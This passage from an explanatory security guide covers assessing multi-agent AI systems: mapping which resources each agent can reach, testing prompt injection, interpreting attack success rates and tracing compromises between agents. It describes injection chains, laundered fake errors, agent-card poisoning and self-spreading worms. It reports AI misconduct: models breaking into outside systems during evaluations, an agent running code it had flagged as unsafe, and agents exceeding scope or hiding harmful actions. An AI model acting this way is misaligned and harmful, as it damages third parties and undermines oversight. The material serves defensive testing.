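An agent's reach is the set of nodes you can get to from the agent by following these edges, in any number of steps. The calculation starts with a set that contains only the agent. Each pass adds every node that an edge leads to from a node already in the set, and the calculation ends when a pass adds nothing new. This also works when the graph contains loops, because each node can be added only once.

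Agent A can write to the queue, which Agent B reads. B can call the vendor database, the container, the outbound web and Agent C. C can call the ledger and the bank API. If we count resources but not agents, A's own list has 1 resource, but A can reach 6: the queue, three more through B and another two through C.

| Agent | Resources on its own list | Resources in its reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1: the queue | 6: the queue, vendor database, container, web, ledger and bank API |
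| B | 3: the vendor database, container and web | 5: the same three, plus the ledger and bank API |
| C | 2: the ledger and bank API | 2: the ledger and bank API |

Agent A has the largest reach but the shortest access list, so a company that ranked its agents by the length of their access lists would examine A last. The queue does not count towards agent B's reach because B can only read from it.

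The "is read by" edge matters because it connects A's permission to write to the queue with B's permission to read it. An access review lists these two permissions separately.

The total is useful for comparing designs. If C stopped accepting requests from B, for example, A's reach would fall from 6 to 4. But the total counts a bank API the same as a container for checking invoices, so the assessor also has to look at what the set contains. An edge only means that influence can pass, so finding out whether an attack is likely to survive every step requires tests of the whole chain.

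A complete graph also extends past the company's own systems. The bank API leads to other people's accounts, and a web request can submit a form on a supplier's website. The company can't map a supplier's network, but it can record what its requests might trigger there and whether anyone could reverse the result.

### Marking the dangerous paths

The next step is to mark where untrusted input enters the graph and which actions are consequential. Input is untrusted if an outsider can write it. An action is consequential if it spends money, changes records that others rely on, sends private data out or is hard to undo.

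Employees can be a source of untrusted input too. Goel describes an agent that helps developers throughout a company and has a login with access to all of the company's source code. An employee with no access to a project could ask the agent for that project's code, as could anyone who had stolen the employee's password. The map should include everyone who can give an agent instructions and mark those who have fewer rights than the agent.

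The assessor then traces every path from an untrusted input to a consequential action. Each path should also have a note of any fixed check that code outside the model enforces along the way. With two untrusted inputs and three consequential actions, the manufacturer has six paths:

| Consequential action | Path from a supplier's email | Path from a web page | Fixed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment through the bank API | A → queue → B → C | B → C | Limit of $10,000 per payment |
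| False entry in the ledger | A → queue → B → C | B → C | None |
| Vendor records sent to an outsider | A → queue → B | B | None |

The paths from a web page are easy to overlook because the manufacturer thinks of its agents as a system for handling email. These paths bypass A, so even if the manufacturer put an excellent filter on incoming email, an attacker could still put instructions on a supplier's website and wait for B to visit it.

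The last row is a case of the lethal trifecta. B has all three abilities, so an assessor could have found this path by examining B alone. An assessor could not have found the paths to a payment by examining only one agent, because B cannot pay anyone and C never reads a web page or a supplier's email.

### How the map goes wrong

A shared service account is one common reason a map can be wrong from the start. A service account is a login for a program instead of a person, and several programs may use the same one for convenience. If A and B shared an account, A could query the vendor database directly. A map based on each agent's job would omit that edge, but a tester who logged in with A's credentials would find it.

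Shared accounts also help permissions grow. Suppose a reporting program starts using B's account, and an administrator gives that account access to the payroll system for a monthly report. B can now read payroll records, so A's reach rises from 6 to 7, although nobody has changed A or thought about B.

Some agents can connect to new tools in the middle of a task, so a list from last month may leave out the tool that matters. An approved tool can also change. Yang and colleagues' software looks for several faults, including "rug pulls", in which a tool turns malicious after users have come to trust it. An update can also change a skill in this way. The assessor can query a running MCP server for its current tools and compare them, including the wording of their descriptions, with the approved list.

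The model treats a tool's description as trusted context, so whoever writes the description can influence the agent even if the agent never calls the tool. The map should show the publisher of each outside tool as an input source, with an edge to every agent that loads the tool's description.

A mistake about isolation can be harder to notice, because it may leave A's total reach unchanged. Suppose a network change lets code in B's container connect to the ledger, which accepts any connection from inside the company. A's reach stays the same, since it already included the ledger. But B can now alter the accounts without going through C, so any checks C applies no longer protect them.

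### An isolation setting nobody tested

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to find a secret on a simulated network. The model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the environment, which an outside partner had built, had a live connection. Neither company knew this. Anthropic thinks that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

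One incident also shows how far "is read by" edges can extend. A model published a malicious package in the public registry programmers use to install Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure, although it hadn't known the company existed when it published the package.

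Anthropic had told these models to attack a target and had switched off the safeguards it applies to its released products, so the incidents don't show how often a business agent would do something similar. They are good evidence that a map based on an agent's instructions or intended design can miss systems the agent can reach, because any such map of these models would have left out the internet.

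According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, the company had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to verify isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape beforehand under close human supervision.

The first review covered about 141,000 test runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from a set of runs that review had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An inventory can miss agents in the same way if the assessor looks only where they expect to find them.

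Anthropic also revised its explanation of why the models attacked real systems. In July it said that the models believed these systems were part of the exercise. By September it thought that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had agreed to investigate. In October, The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reported that the company had found further, less serious cases on live websites. Anthropic restricted internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable.

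The manufacturer can test B's isolation with a short script that runs inside the container. The script tries to connect to the ledger, the payroll system, the bank and a page on the outside web. According to the current map, only the connection to the web page should succeed. The manufacturer can run the script before B starts work and again whenever someone rebuilds the container or changes the network.

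## Testing whether one agent can be taken outside its task

The script in B's container shows which systems B can contact, whichever language model B uses. Whether B would misuse those connections depends on the model, so an assessor has to run B, try to get it to act outside its task, and record what it does. An attacker can try this by asking, as a user, for something outside B's scope, or by planting an instruction in content that B reads.

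### A user asks for more than the job

In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenario, a user outside the privileged IT group got the patching agent to delete the firewall logs. Firewall logs record connections into and out of a network, so deleting them could hide an earlier break-in.

Suppose the operator had written in the agent's instructions that it must only install patches. This would probably make the deletion less likely, but the file system wouldn't enforce it. A scope set only in the instructions depends on the model following them. The model may do so nearly every time, but nothing prevents the deletion when it doesn't.

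Even a model that tries to follow its instructions has to interpret the request. It could mistake tidying up logs for routine maintenance, and the operator can't list every task that isn't patching. If the operator instead removes the agent's permission to change the log folder, the file system will block the deletion however the user words the request.

An assessor can tell these two kinds of limit apart by trying to delete the logs directly with the agent's credentials. If the system refuses, the limit is a real boundary and the assessor doesn't need to try different wordings. If the deletion goes through, only the model's behavior protects the logs, and the assessor has to measure how often the model deletes them when it shouldn't.

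*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition to make agents break their operators' policies. In one example, a user persuades an assistant to make a tool call that opens another patient's medical records, violating the privacy policy. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models and caused over 60,000 policy violations, about one for every 30 attacks.

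A user can also reach much more than another customer's data. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests their team at IBM Research ran on commercial agent products in 2025. One product was a platform where customers build their own agents. Its tools included a Python interpreter that ran code on the provider's servers.

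The testers asked an agent to write code that would give them remote control of the machine it ran on. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The platform also had a debugging screen where users could run their own code without involving the model, so no instruction to the model could have prevented them from doing so.

Inside the container, the testers found unrestricted outbound access and details of the provider's internal services. Data also remained there between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's. The developers had imposed few restrictions because they considered the platform a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before deploying an agent.

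### Content carries the instruction

The other product in the IBM tests was an assistant that diagnoses bugs in code stored on GitHub. Anyone who can view a project can report a bug by opening an "issue". When a developer adds a special tag to the issue, the assistant copies the project to its own server, reads the issue and its comments, and proposes a fix. An attacker can therefore put malicious text in an issue and wait for an unsuspecting developer to tag it.

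The testers found that when the error described in an issue didn't match the code, the assistant often relied on the issue, so they could steer its proposed fix with a false error report. They also got the assistant to run programs of their choosing on its server. Its command-line tool accepted only approved commands, but some of those commands could start other programs.

From that server, the testers could reach stored copies of other projects that used the assistant, so a stranger's bug report on one project could have exposed private code from another.

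The developers had treated the tag as consent to anything the assistant then did. The testers could hide instructions in parts of an issue that GitHub does not display but the assistant reads, so the person giving consent could not see what they were approving. The company's monitoring missed the attack because the actions came from a trusted internal service.

Eykholt and colleagues had access to the assistant's code, which sped up their work. They think a determined attacker could have inferred much the same from its behaviour, but they don't report how many attempts they needed. Their findings show that commercial products can have these weaknesses despite internal review, but two products are too few to show how common they are.

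Some jobs require an agent to read hostile text. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, tested agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on one such job, checking untrusted code for security problems. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf planted instructions in the material under review, and the agents ran malicious code on the user's machine. The agents' safeguards did not stop the attack.

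The institute concludes that agents are unfit for safety-critical and national security work, and that developers can't fix the flaw within the model. The demonstration supports only the narrower claim that this attack can succeed against widely used products. It doesn't establish how often the attack works, and the claim that no fix is possible rests on an argument about how language models are built.

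In June 2025, the firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that many office workers already had. Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and files. An attacker could email instructions to an employee, and if Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could leak private data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

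### Running the test

The manufacturer could test a copy of Agent B with the same model, instructions, tools and permissions. The copy needs a database of invented suppliers and a stand-in for Agent C that records payment requests but pays nobody. Testers can then attack the copy without harming anyone.

**Write the forbidden outcomes first.** Before anyone designs an attack, the assessor lists the actions that would count as failure, in terms that a log can settle. B's list might be:

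- B sends a supplier's record to an outside address.
- B requests a payment whose amount, supplier or bank account doesn't match the order.
- B runs a program that it downloaded from the web.

The choice of outcomes to test can change the result more than the choice of model. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares attacks that aim at a fixed target with attacks that aim for a wrong result close to the correct one. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the fixed-target attacks succeeded within three attempts in 2.3% of cases, and the near-target attacks in 32.4%. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 were 1.5% and 7.5%. B's list should therefore include near misses, such as a request to pay the right supplier slightly too much.

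The assessor should also run B on ordinary work with no attack and count any forbidden outcomes. Without this baseline, testers might attribute an outcome to an attack when B would have produced it anyway. Agents can exceed their scope without an attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts.

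**The test should cover each input source.** The map lists two for B, the shared queue and the web pages it opens, and B might resist an instruction in one but follow it in the other. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

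An attack's chance of success also depends on the kind of work the agent is doing. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within ten attempts in 16.7% of cases involving GitHub but 2.5% of those involving everyday tasks. Testers should write directly to Agent B's queue so that Agent A can't remove anything malicious first. If B withstands the attack, its security doesn't depend on A's judgement.

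Testers should know what defences B has, see what B did after each attempt, and be free to change their approach, because real attackers often have similar opportunities. The GitHub assistant gave detailed feedback even when an attack failed, and attackers could practise on their own projects before attacking a valuable one.

**The assessor should repeat each attack in a fresh session**, because notes in B's memory from one attempt could affect the next. The assessor should decide the number of repetitions beforehand and report unfinished runs separately, because they can distort the success rate. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, the attackers' success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short, so the low figure isn't evidence of resistance.

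**The test should record B's actions.** The record should come from the database, the network and the stand-in for C, because B's own account isn't enough. The model in the IBM test recognised dangerous code and ran it anyway, so a tester who read only its warning might have recorded that the defence worked. An agent can also take the harmful action and then give the user an innocent summary.

Judges also agree more easily on whether an agent completed an attack than on whether it partially complied. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two judges scored the same 14,560 runs of an agent. One counted 819 completed attacks and 298 cases of partial compliance, while the other counted 772 and 1,060. An assessor who included partial compliance in the attack success rate could therefore report 7.6% using the first judge's scores or 12.6% using the second's.

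Finally, the assessor should note whether B still did its assigned task. In the *INFUSE* tests, attackers hijacked Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but its score on the legitimate tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. If B's performance fell similarly, suppliers might go unpaid even when no money reached a criminal.

### What a clean result is worth

If each attack on B has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 87% (1 - 0.98^100). Reducing the rate to 0.2% lowers this to 18%, but an attacker who sends 1,000 emails still has about an 86% chance. To offset a tenfold reduction in the success rate, the attacker has to send about ten times as many emails, which costs little.

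The same reasoning limits what an assessor can conclude when every attack fails. If B resists 50 attacks out of 50, the true success rate could still be about 6%, because at that rate an attacker would fail 50 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05). The test therefore rules out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. When every attack fails, dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

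| Clean tests in a row | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | More than 99% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 86% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But B could pass all 50 tests and still be almost certain to fail against someone who tries 100 times. The limits also apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, so even 3,000 repetitions of a crude attack provide no assurance against a clever one.

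### What the published tests found

In January 2025, CAISI showed that attacks developed for a specific model can succeed much more often than existing ones. Its staff used AgentDojo, an open-source framework in which agents handle simulated email, travel, messaging and banking, to test an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the framework's office tasks. On the office tasks they had held back for testing, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

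The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so the attackers didn't need detailed knowledge of the setting. The model is long out of date, so 81% is not a reliable estimate for a current agent, though the lesson about method is less dated.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. They used automated attacks that generated candidate wordings, scored the results, kept the best candidates and repeated the process. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

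Two of the 12 defenses try to keep the model focused on the user's request, one by marking trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted content. Attackers succeeded against them about 1% of the time with a fixed set of attacks and over 95% of the time with adaptive ones. People and an automated search both attacked a subset of the scenarios. The people collectively succeeded in all of them, and the search succeeded in 69%.

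A supplier's claim of a near-zero rate therefore means little unless the testers could adapt to the defence.

The largest public evidence on indirect injection comes from a competition run by Gray Swan, a security company, with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times (about 3.2%) and hijacked every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

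Each participant wrote text for one place an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a code comment. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Few real attackers would know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

In one respect the rates are too low for an assessor's purposes, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the concealment requirement, which gives the published 8.5%. The manufacturer should care more about the 16%, since it loses money on a payment to a criminal even if the agent doesn't hide it.

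Participants hijacked Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attacks that worked on it also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Existing attacks that have worked on a robust model are therefore a better starting set for an assessor.

CAISI, which helped analyse the data, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such competitions matter more as models learn to resist known attacks. Gray Swan has kept running the competition, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026.

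Some newer models resist prompt injection much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

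The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. The result is impressive, but it comes from the company that sells the agent. By the arithmetic above, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of the situations a browser agent meets, if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of them.

Newer models aren't always safer. In the *INFUSE* tests, attackers hijacked OpenAI's GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, but the much smaller GPT-5 Nano in only 8.4%. A model also has no single attack success rate that a buyer can look up. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate within three attempts ranges from 2.3% to 32.4% depending on the attacker's goal, and a supplier could truthfully quote either figure.

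The most demanding recent test comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the Gray Swan competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They wanted to know whether the problem was solved or the attacks were too weak.

For each of 100 scenarios, 16 AI agents searched for an attack. They worked in pairs, shared notes and copied from each other's best attempts, with a combined limit of 320 attempts. Each attack tried to make the target agent take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session, and the attack tries to make the agent record someone's blood pressure. Because the action is harmless, a model's training to avoid harmful actions doesn't protect it, so the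 test isolates whether the model follows instructions in outside data.

With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the attack succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts, and in 34 by the end. It succeeded in 95 or more scenarios within 150 attempts against three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download. But when the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, it found almost no successful attacks against Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers might have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon was close to immune if they had tested it only with the weaker attacker.

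These rates don't predict thefts from a real product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model, and a model might refuse a harmful request where it would accept a harmless one. In a smaller comparison with those defences on, a different attacking model succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, with at most 25 attempts on each. Assessors who report a clean result should therefore always describe who or what did the attacking.

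### When attempts are not independent

The calculation for 100 attempts assumed that each had the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Several published tests can be used to check this assumption because they give success rates for both one attempt and many. For example, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate within 100 would have been 99%.

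| Test | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% within 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (*Climbing the Hill*) | 2.9% | 7.3% within 10 | 25% |
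| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The tests differ too much to rank the models, but in every row the measured rate is below the prediction, probably because each rate is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. Suppose an attack never works in half of the scenarios and works 10% of the time in the other half. The average is 5%, which would predict a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts. But the attacker will almost certainly succeed in the vulnerable half and never in the rest, so the measured rate will be about 50%.

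If the manufacturer's Agent B belongs to the vulnerable half, the average understates its exposure. The assessor should use B's own results and calculate separately for each attack and each input source.

Attackers can also learn as they go, which makes them succeed more often than they would if their attempts were independent. *Climbing the Hill* describes an attacking model that succeeded within ten attempts in 6.1% of cases against GPT-5.6 Terra, a less robust relative of Sol. Further training against Terra raised that figure to 45.0%. In the DeepMind test, roughly doubling the number of attempts, from 150 to 320, increased the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 34.

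A successful attack is also reusable. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked on, at least half worked again. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker might need 200 attempts to find the first working attack, but could then expect the same text to work about half the time. If a tester finds one working attack on B in 200 attempts, the 0.5% rate accurately describes the search but understates the danger. The tester should rerun that attack many times and report its success rate separately.

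A company can sometimes limit how many attempts an attacker gets, for instance by blocking a sender after the first suspicious email. This helps only if somebody notices the failed attempts, and the company can't see attempts that an attacker practises on a separate copy of the same product.

Averages across different outcomes can also mislead. The five tasks in CAISI's repeated test ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious script often succeeded and had severe consequences, while stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often but would do great damage. Neither fact is visible in the 57% average. For B, the assessor should report each forbidden outcome separately, for example as "2 unauthorised payment requests in 300 attempts", so that the manufacturer can weigh each rate against the damage that outcome would do.

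## Tracing a compromise from one agent to the next

Testing Agent B alone can measure how often a malicious message in its queue produces a payment request, but an outsider can't write to that queue. The attacker has to email Agent A, and the instruction then has to get through A's summary, B's check and C's decision to pay. A chain of agents can stop an attack that would have worked on one of them. It can also make the attack more convincing, because each later agent receives the request from one of the company's own agents.

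### From a supplier's email to a payment

An attack on the manufacturer might go like this:

1. The attacker sends A an email that looks like a supplier's. It includes text, written for a language model, claiming that someone has already approved an overdue invoice for $9,400 and that the money should go to a new account.
2. A writes a summary for the queue. If the email has hijacked A, the summary might read "Approved invoice, $9,400, pay to the new account today". The sender's address and the odd wording of the email are gone.
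3. B takes the summary as its next job, because its instructions are to process whatever is in the queue. It finds the supplier in the vendor database and sends C a payment request.
4. C pays, because the request comes from B and is under $10,000.

A had no permission to pay anyone, and the attacker never had access to the queue, B or C. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in three earlier studies of attacks that spread between agents. The attackers needed no access to the channels between agents, because the first compromised agent passed the attack on in its ordinary output.

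The attack can succeed even if the email doesn't hijack A. If A accurately quotes the email in its summary, it has done its job, but the attacker's sentence still reaches B. An assessor who checks only whether A misbehaves would record a pass.

A tampered tool can start the same process at a later agent. Suppose B uses an outside service to convert currencies, and a criminal takes over that service. The service can then answer a routine query with an instruction as well as an exchange rate. C receives only the request that B sends afterwards.

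Some evidence suggests that models are easier to persuade when the request comes from another agent. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites research in which models went along with malicious requests from other agents, although they had resisted the same text as a direct injection. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026), a study of robot teams, GPT-5.1 scored a perfect 100 for resisting malicious prompts. But it scored 0.62 for infectiousness once a malicious message was circulating among the robots, a risk that a buyer who looked only at the first score would have missed.

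The name on a message matters too. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) measures whether an agent's displayed identity determines whose answer an orchestrator acts on. An orchestrator is an agent that delegates work to other agents and combines their results. The benchmark has 1,890 tasks and covers 16 agent systems. When there was evidence against a risky answer, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72.0% of cases.

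### Four reasons for a bad request

Suppose C receives a request to pay the wrong account. The request could have at least four causes, and each needs a different repair:

| Cause | What happened | Would checking the sender's identity stop it? | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | The real B is following an attacker's instructions | No | Find and block the text that hijacked B |
| Impersonated agent | Someone else is posing as B | Yes, unless they have B's key | Replace the key |
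| Malicious third-party tool | The real B has read a tampered reply or tool description | No | Disconnect the tool |
| Honest error | The real B has passed on a mistake | No | Correct the record |

An attacker may be able to impersonate an agent without breaking any software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them badly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an attacker who takes over the email account an agent uses to send reports and can then send instructions through a channel that looks legitimate.

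A malicious third party can also attack before the agents exchange any messages. In Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for communication between agents, each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it does and how to contact it. Other agents read these cards to decide where to send work. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes an attack that hides an instruction in a card, so that an agent reading it may send a user's private data to the attacker.

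Errors that no attacker caused can still help an attacker. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a small flaw makes a group of agents keep revising their plans and handing tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, which the next agents accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions compromise another agent. An investigator who found only the malicious tool would miss the flaw that led the agent to choose it.

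### Why a genuine sender is not enough

Authentication shows which account sent a message. A digital signature also shows that someone with a particular key produced the message and that nobody has altered it since. If agent B is hijacked, it still has its key, so its signature is as valid on a fraudulent payment request as on an honest one. Replacing the key doesn't help, because the hijacked agent receives the new one.

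*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a pipeline with four parts. A supervisor passes on the task, a researcher gathers documents, a validator approves or rejects the proposed action, and an executor carries it out. The test set had 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. In one attack, a program that forged approvals replaced the validator, and with no further checks, every unsafe action went ahead.

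They then made the executor check a signature on each approval. This made no difference when the attacker had the signing key, as a hijacked validator would, because a signature shows where an approval came from, not whether the action is permitted. A separate policy check, which examined the proposed action instead of the approval, blocked every unsafe action.

The success rate was 100% because the researchers installed the compromised validator themselves, so it shows what can follow a hijack but not how likely one is. The comparison of signatures with policy checks also used only one run of the 60 tasks, but the result about signatures hardly depends on the sample, because a valid signature from a compromised sender passes a signature check by definition.

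### A low-risk tool and an approved payment

In the six agencies' procurement scenario, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and communicate with vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. A malicious actor compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's permissions. The actor can then change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

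The audit log shows the procurement agent approving a payment, which is its job. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners expect such legitimate-looking entries to delay detection. The entry is accurate, but it doesn't record that a tool's output caused the approval.

Someone had presumably rated the tool low risk because it could do little by itself. A safer rule is to rate a tool by what every agent that reads its output can do. A currency converter that can't change anything becomes high risk when an agent with access to a bank account uses it.

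The manufacturer's logs would have the same problem. C's log would show a request from B, B's log would show an item from the queue, and A's log would show an email. None of these entries would be unusual, so an investigator would have to join all three to connect the payment to a stranger.

### Experiments on whole systems

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building groups of agents. In the simplest version, a user asks the system to show the contents of a file. The attacker has put a fake error message in the file, claiming that the only way to view the file is to run it as a program. The agent that reads files reports this "error" to the orchestrator, which asks another agent to run the file. The program then gives the attacker control of the computer.

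The file-reading agent has reported an error, as it should, without following any malicious order, and the orchestrator has tried to solve the problem. Triedman and colleagues describe this as laundering the attacker's request, because the request arrives as the output of a trusted agent.

The researchers ran each variant of the attack ten times on systems using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Gemini 1.5 Flash. A malicious web page got the systems to run the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. (A simple average of the rates reported for each model is higher, at 49% to 77%.) Ordinary prompt injections from earlier research almost never worked on the same systems.

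The most striking results came from systems running on GPT-4o, which never carried out the malicious action when a user asked for it outright but did so in 58% to 90% of runs when the request came through a web page and a series of agents. A test that directly asked each agent to do something harmful would have given these systems an excellent score.

In some runs, an agent noticed the danger, but its warning had no effect. One coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself and added a note not to execute it, but a third agent executed it anyway. In other runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code.

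These models are now old, and a current one might recognise the fake error. The systems also ran in a laboratory. But the more recent experiments suggest that better models have not removed the problem.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents posted in forums, messaged each other and traded goods. Each agent acted for a person, and the models ranged from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5. In one test, the researchers sent a single agent instructions, presented as a relay game, to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, and forward the instructions to another agent.

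The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each one disclosed private data. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then they had made over 100 calls to language models, at their owners' expense.

Another test shows why looking for the attacker's words may not be enough. The researchers asked one agent to act as an "onboarding buddy" for a second agent and report back on its setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the request, and nothing in the questionnaire pointed to the attacker. Over five messages, the second agent revealed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact.

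Asking other agents for confirmation could also fail. The researchers registered three accounts with official-sounding names, and each told the target that the other two could confirm its story. This convinced many agents, but some refused, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential". Authentication would have accepted all three accounts.

Microsoft Research doesn't give success rates for most of these attacks, so its results show that the attacks are possible but give little indication of how often they work. Microsoft also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in an earlier simulated marketplace, while even GPT-5 struggled in the network. The comparison can't show that the network caused the difference, because the model and the attacks also changed.

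A compromise can also keep spreading after the conversation that started it ends. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack on agents that keep their standing instructions in a file they can edit. A message causes the agent to add the attack to this file. The software loads the file at the start of every session, so the model treats the addition as an instruction from its owner. The agent then sends the attack to other agents in shared channels.

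*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models on an isolated test system. It survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. Versions that spread through a web link or a skill averaged more than four hops from agent to agent, in tests that stopped after five hops. A version that relied on each agent to write out the attack again averaged three hops because the wording degraded.

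A filter on commands could block the harmful program without stopping the spread. The agent then carried the attack without visible harm, but could become dangerous if someone later gave it more permissions. Even the best warning in the agents' instructions only reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%.

In a second attack, Safin and colleagues hid a forged approval in a document that the researcher agent read. This time a real model acted as the validator, and it never approved an unsafe task, even without the signature and policy checks. But the forged approval led it to reject 59% of the legitimate tasks, so an attacker who can't get a false invoice paid might still be able to block payment of real ones.

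*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which studies attacks that spread through files people share, cites an experiment with social media posts in which the attack never made a second hop. So a successful attack on one agent doesn't guarantee that it will spread to the next.

### Two disclosures about commercial products

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage IT requests, and its Now Assist agents can find each other and share work. Aaron Costello, then at the security firm AppOmni, set up two of them for an administrator. One sorted support tickets, and the other could read and change records.

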